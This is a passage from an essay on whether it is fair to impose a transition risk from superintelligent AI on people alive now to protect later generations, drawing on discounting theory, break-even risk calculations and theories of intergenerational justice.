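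The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has applied a version of the netting argument to his own choices. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A developer who launched at 2% would satisfy Aaronson but override everyone with a lower limit. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th, but the protection from other dangers would not be 35 times as great.

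Competition makes it likely that an optimist will decide whether to deploy a dangerous system. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse", in which the developers most likely to deploy such a system are those who most underestimate the danger. Suppose ten developers independently judge a system whose true risk is 10%, and each has an even chance of thinking the risk is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them thinks so is 99.9%. If any developer who thinks so goes ahead, the world will almost certainly run the 10% risk, even if most of the developers think the risk is higher than 5%.

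The people who decide may also have unusual moral views. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and so aim to maximise the total welfare of all sentient beings. If that is right, they are more likely than other people to accept danger now for the sake of later lives. Shulman and Thornley note that many members of the public reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Decision-makers also have private reasons, among which Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence. He also expects that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others.

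It makes more sense to apply the test to the companies and the governments that could restrain them as a group than to each company alone, even though, as Bostrom says, nobody has full control over the timing. A single company might argue that a rival would build the same system anyway, so its own launch hardly changes the risk and transfers almost none of it. But if every company reasons this way, the world runs the whole transition risk although no single choice seems to create it.

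A company can impose a risk on its contemporaries and transfer risk between generations in the same act. The conflict over how the decision is made today is largely among the living, but the transfer could remain even if they all agreed. Suppose every adult in the world voted for AI after a careful public debate. The choice would no longer be imposed on those adults, though it would still be imposed on young children. If most of the protection came after 105 years, the voters would still have taken on a danger mainly for other people's benefit. Their consent would make the transfer voluntary, much as it does in insurance.

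### Causing a danger and failing to remove one

Many people think it is worse to cause a danger than to fail to remove one. On this view, developers who launch a superintelligence impose a new risk, the transition risk, on the living. If they decline to launch it, they impose no new risk on anyone, even if far more people eventually die, because later generations would have faced the background hazard anyway.

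A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would reject the distinction. In the example above, declining to build AI leads to 5 billion expected deaths in a catastrophe within a thousand years, and building it leads to 0.8 billion. Someone who counts every death equally would not care that developers would have caused one set of deaths and merely allowed the other.

The distinction is also hard to apply because people cause most of the background hazard too. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, and natural events contribute at most 1 in 870,000 a year, they account for no more than about a thousandth of it. People alive today maintain nuclear arsenals and develop the biology that could make engineered pandemics possible. If they hand these dangers down, they are doing more than failing to rescue their descendants, and removing the dangers would partly be fixing a problem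 they helped create. They are less responsible for weapons that later generations will invent and build.

Responsibility for a danger does not settle who should bear the risk of removing it. A company that has left explosives under a town ought to dig them up, but it should first try to evacuate the residents. Nobody can evacuate bystanders from an AI catastrophe. It would kill the people who built the arsenals and laboratories, but also children and the citizens of countries that never had either.

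The distinction between causing harm and allowing it counts against developers more than against governments. A government that lets a company build a dangerous AI system only allows the danger, just as it would only allow later pandemics by banning the system. But protecting people from dangers that others create is one of a government's main duties, and it owes that protection most clearly to the people who already live under its laws.

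## What does discounting do to the trade?

To compare costs now with benefits decades later, economists use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future benefit loses weight. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. AI's protection against other catastrophes goes mostly to later generations, so a high discount rate could make it look too small to justify the risk to people alive now, but only part of the usual rate applies to deaths and extinction.

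### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about saving in 1928:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate for consumption, δ is pure time preference and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, much like γ in Jones's model of AI and growth.

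If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer than we are. With η at 1, an extra dollar will then add a seventh as much to someone's welfare as it does today. With η at 2, it will add about a fiftieth as much. Beard and Kaczmarek recount a dispute about η in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured a fairly high η, which he described as an aversion to inequality between generations. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, and Chris Taylor objected that an η of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person today to help someone a fifth as rich, even if more than 99% of the money were lost along the way.

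The part of the discount rate that reflects rising incomes does not apply to deaths. A richer person gets less from an extra dollar, but someone who dies in a catastrophe loses the rest of their life. If growth makes lives better, extinction in a rich century destroys more welfare than extinction in a poor one. An analyst who puts a money value on future lives can still discount that value at the full rate *r*, but only after raising it in line with income growth.

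A discount rate can also include the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction and gave this as his only reason for a positive δ. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for about 90% as much as one today. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such risks belonged in the estimate of a policy's expected effects, not in a discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek regard this as partly a dispute about words, since both methods can give the same answer. But where the extinction risk enters the calculation matters a great deal for AI, because AI would change that risk.

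Applying a discount rate to extinction also requires a moral assumption that most uses of discounting can avoid. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* explains that the standard framework takes population size as given. Anyone who uses it to compare populations of different sizes is committed to total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. People who think the absence of future generations is no loss would reject the following calculation at any discount rate.

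### The break-even risk

Suppose that the population and everyone's welfare stay constant, and count one year of humanity's welfare as 1. Without AI, welfare *t* years from now has a weight of e^(−δ*t*), and humanity survives to enjoy it with probability e^(−λ*t*). Adding this up over all future years gives 1/(δ + λ). With AI, humanity survives the transition with probability 1 − *x* and then faces the smaller hazard λ₁, so the total is (1 − *x*)/(δ + λ₁). The two totals are equal when

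*x* = (λ − λ₁) / (δ + λ)

This is the break-even risk, the largest transition risk at which building AI is still worth it by this standard. The table shows how it falls as δ rises:

| Pure time preference (δ) | Weight of welfare 200 years ahead | AI ends a hazard of 0.1% a year | AI halves a hazard of 0.1% a year | AI ends a hazard of 0.01% a year | AI ends a hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
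| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 17% | 8% | 2% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.7% | 40% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% | 25% |

If AI would completely eliminate a background hazard of 0.1% a year, then without discounting, any transition risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. A pure time preference (δ) of 0.5% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk to 17%. A 10% transition risk is worth taking only if δ is below 0.9% a year, and a 20% risk only if δ is below 0.4%.

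Discounting matters because the protection comes late. With a 10% transition risk and a hazard of 0.1%, the break-even date is 105 years away. At a δ of 0.1%, the years before that date carry only 10% of the total weight, so the later gains easily outweigh the losses. At 1.5%, those years carry 79% of the weight. Without discounting, the gains take about 215 years to make up for the early losses. At 0.5% they take about 280 years, and above 0.9% they never make up for the losses.

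If the background hazard were 1% a year, AI would protect people much sooner, and a 10% transition risk would be worth taking at any discount rate δ below 9%. So a high discount rate is a problem for the netting argument only if most of the protection comes late.

The calculation leaves out growth, which would help the argument. Growth is a reason to discount money, but also to care more about the survival of later generations. If humanity's total welfare grew by 1% a year, through a larger population or better lives, the growth would cancel one percentage point of pure time preference. A δ of 1.5% would then give a break-even risk of 17% instead of 6%.

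It also assumes that the hazard would last forever without AI. Suppose instead that humanity had a 1% chance each year of ending the hazard for good by some other means. This chance enters the formula in the same way as pure time preference, so the break-even risk becomes λ/(δ + λ + 1%). With δ at zero and a hazard of 0.1%, this is about 9%. Someone who does not discount future welfare could therefore still reject a 10% transition risk if they are moderately hopeful that people can end the hazard without AI.

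### Now, later or never

Discounting makes much less difference to the choice between launching AI now and launching it later. In Binder's model, humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to λ/(*r* + λ), where *r* now means the rate of safety progress, not a discount rate. With constant welfare and pure time preference at rate δ, that threshold becomes λ/(*r* + λ + δ). If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years with no discounting and 30 years with a δ of 1.5%.

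As in Bostrom's timing model, impatience lengthens the wait because it removes most of the weight given to distant benefits without reducing the weight given to the danger at launch. If safety improved by only 1% a year, a δ of 1.5% would lengthen the best wait from 79 years to about 164. Here too, the effect could reverse if life after AI were much better.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

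Stern's 0.1% discount rate happens to equal the background hazard in most of these examples, which makes it easier to count the hazard twice by mistake. If an analyst discounts at Stern's 0.1% and also multiplies each year's welfare by humanity's chance of surviving a 0.1% hazard, the break-even risk comes out at 50%. But if Stern's 0.1% stands only for the risk of extinction, the right answer is 100%. The analyst has counted the hazard twice in the case without AI, and has still counted it once in the case with AI, even after AI has ended it.

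Counting the hazard only in the discount rate would be worse. The same rate would then apply with and without AI, so AI would appear to protect nobody, and no transition risk would be worth taking.

Beard and Kaczmarek avoid both errors by letting a discount rate include only the part of extinction risk that does not depend on the choice under consideration. If the choice would change a risk, analysts should count that risk directly as a cost or benefit. Mintz-Woo's *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) offers a more general test. Analysts may discount for an event if it lies outside their model and if, once it had happened, they would no longer care which policy they had chosen. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would pass this test in most decisions, because it would wipe out the benefits of every policy alike, but the dangers that AI is supposed to remove fail it.

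We can count the hazard that would remain after a successful transition, λ₁, as part of the discount rate without changing the break-even risk. Suppose AI would cut a hazard of 0.1% a year to 0.02%. With no pure time preference, the formula gives a break-even risk of 80%. It also gives 80% if we treat the unavoidable 0.02% as a discount rate and the other 0.08% as a hazard that AI ends.

### The case against pure time preference

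Philosophers have mostly thought that pure time preference across generations should be zero. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, although he accepted that we are less sure of our effects on people in the distant future. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, so the view that it should be zero does not depend on wanting to maximise total welfare.

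Ramsey may not have been as firm as that phrase suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek point to another passage, in which he wrote that he saw time as well as space in perspective. He expected that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but this was so far off that its present value "at compound discount is almost nothing".

The basic argument against discounting, as the philosopher Simon Caney puts it, is that when people live should not affect what they are owed, because it does not make them more or less deserving or their needs more or less pressing. In a 1992 essay, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against the usual justifications for a social discount rate. They argued, for example, that if distant effects are less certain, we should discount them for uncertainty and not for distance, since some distant effects are nearly certain and some close ones are not.

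Compounding also leads to results that are hard to accept. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. At 3%, the same would be true after about 700 years.

But a δ of zero can require enormous sacrifices. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation could make, with a small return to every later generation forever. Without pure time preference, almost any sacrifice by the first generation would be worthwhile, because endless generations would benefit. Arrow thought this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Joseph Heath likewise says in *Climate Ethics* that a zero rate, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications.

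The top row of the table has the same problem, since it implies that people alive today should accept a 99% chance of extinction to end a hazard of 0.1% a year. But a positive δ is a clumsy remedy. Parfit's answer to Arrow's kind of worry was that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones, which is different from believing that later people matter less. Someone who finds the 99% gamble monstrous probably objects to what it would do to the people exposed to it, and would still object if told that people in the year 4000 count in full.

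### Can later people matter less to us?

A parent can care more about their own child without thinking that other children are worth less. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?*, bases an argument for discounting on this kind of partiality. The next generation are our children, the one after are our grandchildren, and later generations are ever more distant relatives. If we may favour close relatives over distant ones, we may give each generation less weight than the one before it.

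An obvious objection is that most people in the next generation are somebody else's children. Mogensen replies that humanity can have reasons as a group that its members lack individually. He imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. One is the first parent's son, another is the second parent's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer saving both children to saving their own child and the stranger. Yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, present humanity as a whole might have a special reason to care for the next generation. Mogensen lists risks from AI among the problems that call for this global point of view.

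Parfit argued that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child.

Kinship supports only limited discounting, though, because it adds extra concern for relatives to the concern we owe everyone. We should therefore not value our descendants, however distant, less than strangers alive today. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person now would count for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Mogensen thinks that could be right only if we also valued one member of our own group above 1,710 living strangers, which seems to him excessive clan loyalty.

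He also thinks people are permitted, but not required, to favour themselves over their descendants, so the living could choose to accept danger for the sake of later generations. They are less free to accept it on their children's behalf, because he thinks some partiality towards close relatives is a duty. This matters for AI because children alive at the transition would face the danger along with their parents.

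Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and argues that distance in time itself weakens some duties. He imagines a woman in a bunker who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked think she should save the 5,000. If the discount rate is constant, this implies a rate of at least 0.26% a year.

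Lloyd's explanation is that people who live close together in time share many of the same moral burdens. The woman and the people of the first town can affect many events that will be over, and so beyond anyone's influence, by the time the people of the second town face their missile. He compares the resulting bond to friendship. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens matter in this way. They describe a divorced couple who regard each other as strangers but have the same duties to their children. They say it would be preposterous for the father to save his former wife from a fire instead of his daughter on the grounds that he and his former wife share more duties.

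### Why a floor matters more than a rate

Lloyd agrees that saving one person today could never be more urgent than saving a billion people, however far in the future they live. He concludes that the weight we give people should fall towards some minimum above zero the further in the future they live. Mogensen's view also requires a minimum, because our duties to strangers do not weaken with time.

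A floor like this can undo most of discounting's effect on the netting argument. Suppose the weight falls by about 1.5% a year at first but levels off at one five-hundredth, and that AI would end a background hazard of 0.1% a year. The break-even risk is then 7% if we count the next thousand years, 26% if we count ten thousand, and 76% if we count a hundred thousand. Without the floor, it would stay at about 6% however far ahead we looked. The floor makes this difference because there could be so many distant people that they dominate the total, even though each has very little weight.

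So even someone who strongly prefers to help people close to them in time may have to accept a large transition risk. Lloyd thinks the floor might well be below one five-hundredth, which he considers low enough that giving to a malaria charity is better than reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. With a floor of one fifty-thousandth, the break-even risk over a hundred thousand years is 9%. The verdict on AI depends heavily on the floor, and nobody has a good method for choosing one.

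A society that uses a changing discount rate may make plans that it later wants to reverse. It might decide today to favour people living in 300 years over people living in 250 years, then change its mind as the earlier group comes closer. Mogensen thinks this is acceptable for societies, because later generations are different people with different relatives. Nobody could reverse an AI launch, so only the views of those who made the decision would ever take effect.

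### Who else can help

Beard and Kaczmarek defend time preference on the grounds that only people alive now can help people alive now, whereas later people can also get help from each other. They compare this to miners trapped in two shafts joined by a one-way tunnel. Miners in the first shaft can help people in either shaft, while miners in the second can help only each other. If everyone in the first shaft gave equal attention to both groups, the people in the second would receive more help overall, so those in the first should prioritize their own companions.

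The comparison fits the AI case quite well in one respect. Only people alive before the transition can protect themselves from it, while people in the twenty-second century could work on preventing pandemics in the twenty-third. It fails if a catastrophe comes first, because then there would be nobody in the second shaft to help. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what we should do if we knew that later people could help one another but wouldn't.

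They argue that pure time preference does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction, and for AI safety the arithmetic supports them. Reducing the transition risk by one percentage point saves 1% of everything that would follow a success, whatever the discount rate, because an AI catastrophe would take away the near years as well as the distant ones. But the value of ending a small background hazard shrinks quickly as δ rises. Discounting therefore weakens the case for accepting a risk from AI but barely affects the case for reducing that risk.

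Discounting affects the living as well as the unborn, because generations overlap. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that at 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren, who may all be alive at once. So among people alive at the transition, the young would get less weight, although they have more years to lose.

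A strict person-affecting view has much the same effect as a high discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if only people alive today mattered, the weight of the future would fall at the rate of human mortality, which was about 0.8% in 2021. But mortality among people alive today will rise as they age, and Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies an average of 2.5% a year. With δ at 2.5%, the break-even risk for a hazard of 0.1% a year is 4%. Bostrom's model gives the same figure for people whose only gain from AI is protection from that hazard.

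### Do philosophers misunderstand economists?

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about δ, the pure rate of time preference. Stern discounted future welfare only for the chance of extinction, which he put at 0.1% a year, while Nordhaus used 1.5% and criticised Stern for taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". If AI would end a hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even risk is 100% under Stern's ethics and 6% at Nordhaus's rate.

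Nordhaus wanted the overall discount rate to match the interest rates that people pay and receive. Philosophers usually object that we cannot infer from market behaviour how much later generations matter. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that these philosophers often attribute to economists a view that economists need not hold. On Mogensen's reading of Kelleher, the view is that a discounted total must express an impartial judgment of value. It could instead express what a particular group of people has reason to favour.

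Kelleher's later *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024) distinguishes two ways economists use discount rates. Some economists rank possible futures from best to worst, and he agrees that ethics has a legitimate place in choosing δ for that purpose. Others look for arrangements in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose people alive today pollute, and their descendants would pay them to pollute less. The two groups cannot meet, but governments could borrow to compensate people now and leave the debt to those who benefit. To find out whether the payment would be large enough, economists use an interest rate to convert future money into present money. That rate reflects what people now would accept in exchange for later payment, not how much later people matter.

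Kelleher's reply seems right about pollution, but it does little to support the netting argument. Jones valued a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death at $100,000 per person. By that measure, an American whose risk of dying in an existential catastrophe rose from 3.9% to 10% would need about $600,000 in compensation, more than six years' GDP per person. No government could borrow that much for everyone. The method also assumes that later people will exist and have preferences, which an AI catastrophe would prevent.

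Another defence of discounting is that many people would rather have good things sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) grants that this preference is some reason to discount within one life, but finds no equivalent reason across generations, where one person waits and another benefits.

### What experts and the public think

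In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 economists who had written on discounting. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, those three rates give break-even risks of 100%, 17% and 8%. A 10% transition risk would be acceptable at the median rate but not at the mean. The economists agreed much more about the overall discount rate, and more than three-quarters were comfortable with 2%.

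Frikk Nesje and colleagues put similar questions to philosophers and reported in 2023 that philosophers and economists support similar climate policies, though for different reasons. That agreement may not extend to AI. Two people can arrive at the same overall discount rate, one through a high δ and the other through a high η. Only δ applies to extinction, so they would disagree about the transition risk.

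In 1994 Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported from surveys of the public that the typical respondent thought saving one life today was as good as saving about 45 lives a hundred years from now. That amounts to discounting lives at 3.8% a year, which gives a break-even risk of under 3%.

In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick showed how much such results depend on the question. Lloyd reports several of his findings:

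- Asked to compare one death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, 64% said that the two were equally bad.
- Given a choice between saving 300 lives in this generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80% preferred to spread the lives out.
- Asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 this year, the median respondent said 324.
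- Offered 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years, 54% chose the option that saved more people now and fewer in total.

The answer of 324 implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year and a break-even risk of 8%. People who called the two deaths equally bad implied a rate of zero and a break-even risk of 100%. Frederick suspected that offering people a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later might itself suggest that they should discount. Some may also have doubted that the later lives would be saved, which reflects uncertainty rather than a preference about time.

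Lloyd argues that the surveys are compatible with discounting, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He may be right, but then we cannot determine δ from the surveys. A number that changes this much with the wording of the questions is a poor basis for defending or rejecting a 10% risk of extinction.

### Official rates

Governments use discount rates that would greatly reduce the value placed on later protection if applied without adjustment. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year, which falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away. The 3.5% consists of 2% for rising consumption, 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophes and other shocks that could wipe out a policy's benefits. For risks to life and health, the Treasury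 drops the 2%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer.

That leaves a rate of 1.5%, which would give a break-even risk of 6% for a hazard of 0.1% a year. But 1 percentage point of that rate is an allowance for catastrophe, and part of this allowance would cover the same risk that AI is meant to reduce. Using only the remaining 0.5%, which is pure time preference, raises the break-even risk to 17%.

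US federal guidance issued in 2003 gave agencies two discount rates: 3%, based on returns to savers, and 7%, based on returns to private investment. The Biden administration replaced these with a rate of 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance in 2025. All these rates were designed for regulations that cost money and bring benefits over a few decades, and none is an estimate of δ. An official who applied the 7% rate to human survival would conclude that extinction in 200 years hardly matters.

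### What a weight cannot settle

Greaves points out that discounting belongs to the theory of the good, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. Whether someone may bring about the better outcome is a separate question. Many people believe that an act can be wrong even when it leads to the best result, for instance because it breaks a promise or violates someone's rights.

With a δ of 0.5% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even risk is 17%, so a 10% transition risk that ends the hazard passes the test. The result is the same whether the people facing the 10% risk have agreed to it, voted against it or are too young to understand it. Changing δ alters how much the safety of later generations is worth, but no value of δ can show that one generation may be put in danger to protect later ones.

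## What do norms of fairness between generations require?

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant found it strange that earlier generations toil on a building in which only the last of them will live. He thought this was unavoidable, because human reason takes many lifetimes to develop, and each person dies while "the species is immortal". The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw a kind of unfairness in this, since later people benefit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. A character in one of his books asks whether the living should be pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on.

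The complaint fits an AI transition better than it fits ordinary progress. People who died in a failed transition would have their lives cut short, whereas Kant's builders at least lived out theirs. The transition would also put at risk the survival of the species, which Kant took for granted.

### From wealth to danger

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, called such feelings natural but misplaced. He argued that benefits can only flow forwards in time, and that a fact nobody can change cannot be unjust, though a society's way of dealing with it can be. He proposed the just savings principle, a rule for how much each generation should put aside for the next, in knowledge and institutions as well as machines.

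Rawls imagines people choosing a rule for how much each generation should save, without knowing which generation they belong to. They ask how much they would save for their children and grandchildren, and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their parents and grandparents, and look for an amount that seems fair from both sides. Poor generations would have to save less than rich ones. Once just institutions are secure, each generation only has to preserve them. Rawls thinks maximising total welfare could instead require poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for much richer ones.

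Under Rawls's savings rule, every generation gains except possibly the first, which gives without receiving. The rule fits AI badly because a society can spread saving over many generations and adjust it to what each can afford, whereas most of the risk of an AI transition would fall on the people alive at the time. They would be in the position of Rawls's first generation, and some or all of them might die.

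His question about parents and grandparents is still useful. Few people today would feel entitled to demand that everyone alive in 1950 run a 10% risk of extinction to spare us from nuclear war and pandemics. We might think they should have spent a lot of money on it, or accepted a much smaller risk. If we would not demand the larger gamble of our grandparents, it is hard to see how we could owe it to our grandchildren. This implies that justice between generations does not require the gamble, but not that taking it would be wrong.

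Saving more for later generations than justice requires may be unjust. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He did not apply it to saving, because later generations cannot help the poorest earlier one. Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, argue that the principle does apply to saving once just institutions are in place. A generation that gives its surplus to its successors instead of its own poorest members leaves those members worse off than they needed to be. On their view, each generation should therefore pass on as much as it received, and no more.

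Applied to danger, this rule would let people who inherited a hazard of 0.1% a year pass on the same hazard. Taking a 10% risk to eliminate the hazard would be unfair to the living. But unlike leaving later people more money, protecting them from danger need not leave the living worse off. Better monitoring for new diseases, for example, helps both. If people alive today are raising the hazard, they are passing on less safety than they received, and the rule obliges them to do something about it.

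Economic growth strengthens the complaint about saving, since a sacrifice for richer descendants takes from the worse off and gives to the better off. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000) that climate policy need not work this way. Rich countries would pay for at least the first 50 years of cutting emissions, he wrote, and the benefits would go to the descendants of people in poor countries. He compared this to foreign aid, because the payers would be richer than the people they helped, even though those people would live later.

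This led Schelling to a puzzle that economists have mostly ignored, according to Tol (2026) in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate*. The people who benefit will probably be better off than their parents, so why would rich countries that do little for the parents make sacrifices for the children? Schelling also asked whether there were better ways to help. Tol gives the example of Bangladesh, where early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll of a major flood or hurricane from hundreds of thousands to hundreds.

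In an AI transition, unlike in foreign aid, some of the poorest people alive would be risking their lives for the safety of people much better off. The transition would endanger a farmer in Malawi as much as a shareholder in California, and people born two centuries from now would probably be richer than the farmer and perhaps richer than the shareholder too.

But being richer does not make someone safe. Rendall, in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, also warns that later people may be richer on average without being richer in every possible future. The later people who most need AI's protection are those who would otherwise die in a catastrophe, and they would not be better off than us in any way that matters.

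### One example, four verdicts

We can compare norms of fairness using two generations of equal size, one alive now and one born after the transition. With AI, people alive now face a 10% risk of dying in an existential catastrophe, and anyone born later faces none. Without AI, the risk is 4% for people alive now and 8% for the later generation. The later generation's risk is higher only because it covers an 80-year life, while people alive now have 40 years left on average.

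The table shows how the choice fares under four norms, then repeats the comparison with more later generations facing the same risks. In each cell, the figure with AI comes first. The bottom row gives priority to the worse off by squaring each generation's risk before adding, so a percentage point counts more for people already in greater danger.

| Norm | One later generation | Two later generations | Ten later generations |
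|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 10 v 12: AI | 10 v 20: AI | 10 v 84: AI |
| Lowest risk for those most at risk | 10 v 8: no AI | 10 v 8: no AI | 10 v 8: no AI |
| Smallest gap between generations | 10 v 4: no AI | 10 v 4: no AI | 10 v 4: no AI |
| Priority to the worse off | 100 v 80: no AI | 100 v 144: AI | 100 v 656: AI |

Priority is the only norm under which adding generations changes whether AI is better. The stronger the priority, the more later generations it takes for AI to be better. With a very weak priority, one is enough. If we raise each risk to the tenth power instead of squaring it, AI becomes better only with ten.

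The two extreme norms have consequences that are hard to accept. If only the highest risk counts, sparing the living two percentage points of risk matters more than preventing deaths in a million later generations. If only the total counts, ten later generations would justify any transition risk below 84%. If we square each generation's risk before adding, the limit on transition risk is about 9% with one later generation, 12% with two and 26% with ten. These limits seem more reasonable, but they still rise towards 100% as we add generations, so giving priority to the worse off weakens the netting argument but doesn't defeat it.

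Equality is also a doubtful guide here. Exposing people now to an 8% risk as well would close the gap in the example but help nobody. Equality is a reason to share a danger that can't be avoided, but it only weakly supports keeping one that people could remove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out several versions of another view, that what matters is whether people have enough. Applied to danger, this view might limit the risk that anyone should face over their life, much as official rules on nuclear waste limit the risk to later people. If the limit is 9%, the living exceed it with AI, and nobody exceeds it without AI. If the limit is 5%, the living still exceed it with AI, but every later generation exceeds it without AI, so the case for AI grows with the number of those generations. The verdict therefore depends on the limit chosen, and critics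 object that any such limit is arbitrary.

These comparisons all leave out people who would never be born. If never being born counts as a loss like dying in a catastrophe, a failed transition also deprives later people of their lives, so everyone faces a 10% risk with AI. Without AI, people alive today face a 4% risk and a person born two centuries from now faces 24%, so all four norms favour AI. If the later person is instead born thirty years after the transition, their risk without AI is only about 10%, and the total and priority norms both favour no AI. The dispute over whether extinction deprives later people of anything can therefore matter more than the choice of norm.

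### Fair chances and fair results

So far the example has compared people's chances before anyone knows how things will turn out. But we can also ask whether the results are fair. Suppose a rescuer has these options for two people in danger, Ann and Bob:

- Ann dies and Bob lives.
- A coin toss decides which of them dies.
- A coin toss decides whether both die or neither does.

Each option leads to one death on average, so someone who only adds up expected deaths would be indifferent between them. *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (Piacquadio, 2017) describes two objections that economists and philosophers have raised to this indifference. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 for giving people equal chances, which favours tossing a coin between Ann and Bob over letting Ann die. John Broome and Marc Fleurbaey argued for equal results, which favours the option where Ann and Bob either both live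 or both die.

These concerns can conflict, so no rule can fully satisfy both. Suppose the rescuer improves the toss between Ann and Bob so that each has a 49% risk of dying, with a small chance that both live. Each would have a 50% risk if they shared the same fate, so anyone who goes by people's chances should prefer the improved toss. But it almost always leaves one person dead and the other alive, so someone who cares enough about equal results will still prefer the shared fate.

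AI raises the same conflict between judging fairness by chances and judging it by results. The chances are unequal, since the living face a 10% risk of dying in a catastrophe and later people face none. Judged by results, AI looks quite different, because it never leaves one generation safe while a catastrophe kills the other. If the transition fails, the living die and there is no later generation. If it succeeds, nobody in either generation dies in a catastrophe. Without AI, there is a chance of nearly 8% that people alive today live out their lives and a catastrophe kills the later generation.

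Equal results are a weak reason to prefer AI, though, if extinction is what makes them equal.

Piacquadio tries to respect both concerns by first asking how a society that cared only about equality would use its resources. He calls the answer the reference. For example, a society might have 100 units of goods, and whatever it saves will either double or halve by the time the next generation uses it. It could consume 50 and save 50, so that the next generation gets either 100 or 25. On one common way of valuing risky outcomes, an even chance of 100 or 25 is exactly as good as a sure 50, because the higher average of 62.5 makes up for the risk.

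Society may depart from the reference, with two restrictions. Under the first, which protects equal chances, it is not an improvement to take from a generation that has less than its reference share and give the same expected amount to one that has more. Under the second, which protects equal results, it is not an improvement to make a generation's good outcomes better and its bad outcomes worse while keeping its average the same.

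In *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, Piacquadio adds that it is better to learn the outcome of a risk early, because society then has more opportunity to treat generations equally. For AI, this supports testing a system before launch, but not launching early to find out whether it is safe, since nobody could adjust anything after a failure.

A drawback of this approach is that a society following it may later want to abandon its own plans. It also does not directly cover an AI transition, because Piacquadio takes the chance of extinction as given, whereas AI would change it. He also assumes that each generation is born after its own risks have been settled, so nobody in his model is alive while the danger passes. His idea that people who bear more risk should get more on average still seems reasonable, and in the case of AI it would entitle the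 living to something in return for the risk they bear.

Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber propose a different rule, which describes each possible person by how well their life would go and how likely they are to exist. It ranks people from worst off to best off, regardless of when they live, and gives less weight to those who are better off. This protects poor early generations from large sacrifices for rich later ones without treating people as less important for living later. Someone who died at 40 in a failed transition would rank about the same as someone who died at 40 in a later pandemic. Under this rule, the living would therefore have no special complaint about facing most of the danger, as long as fewer people died young overall.

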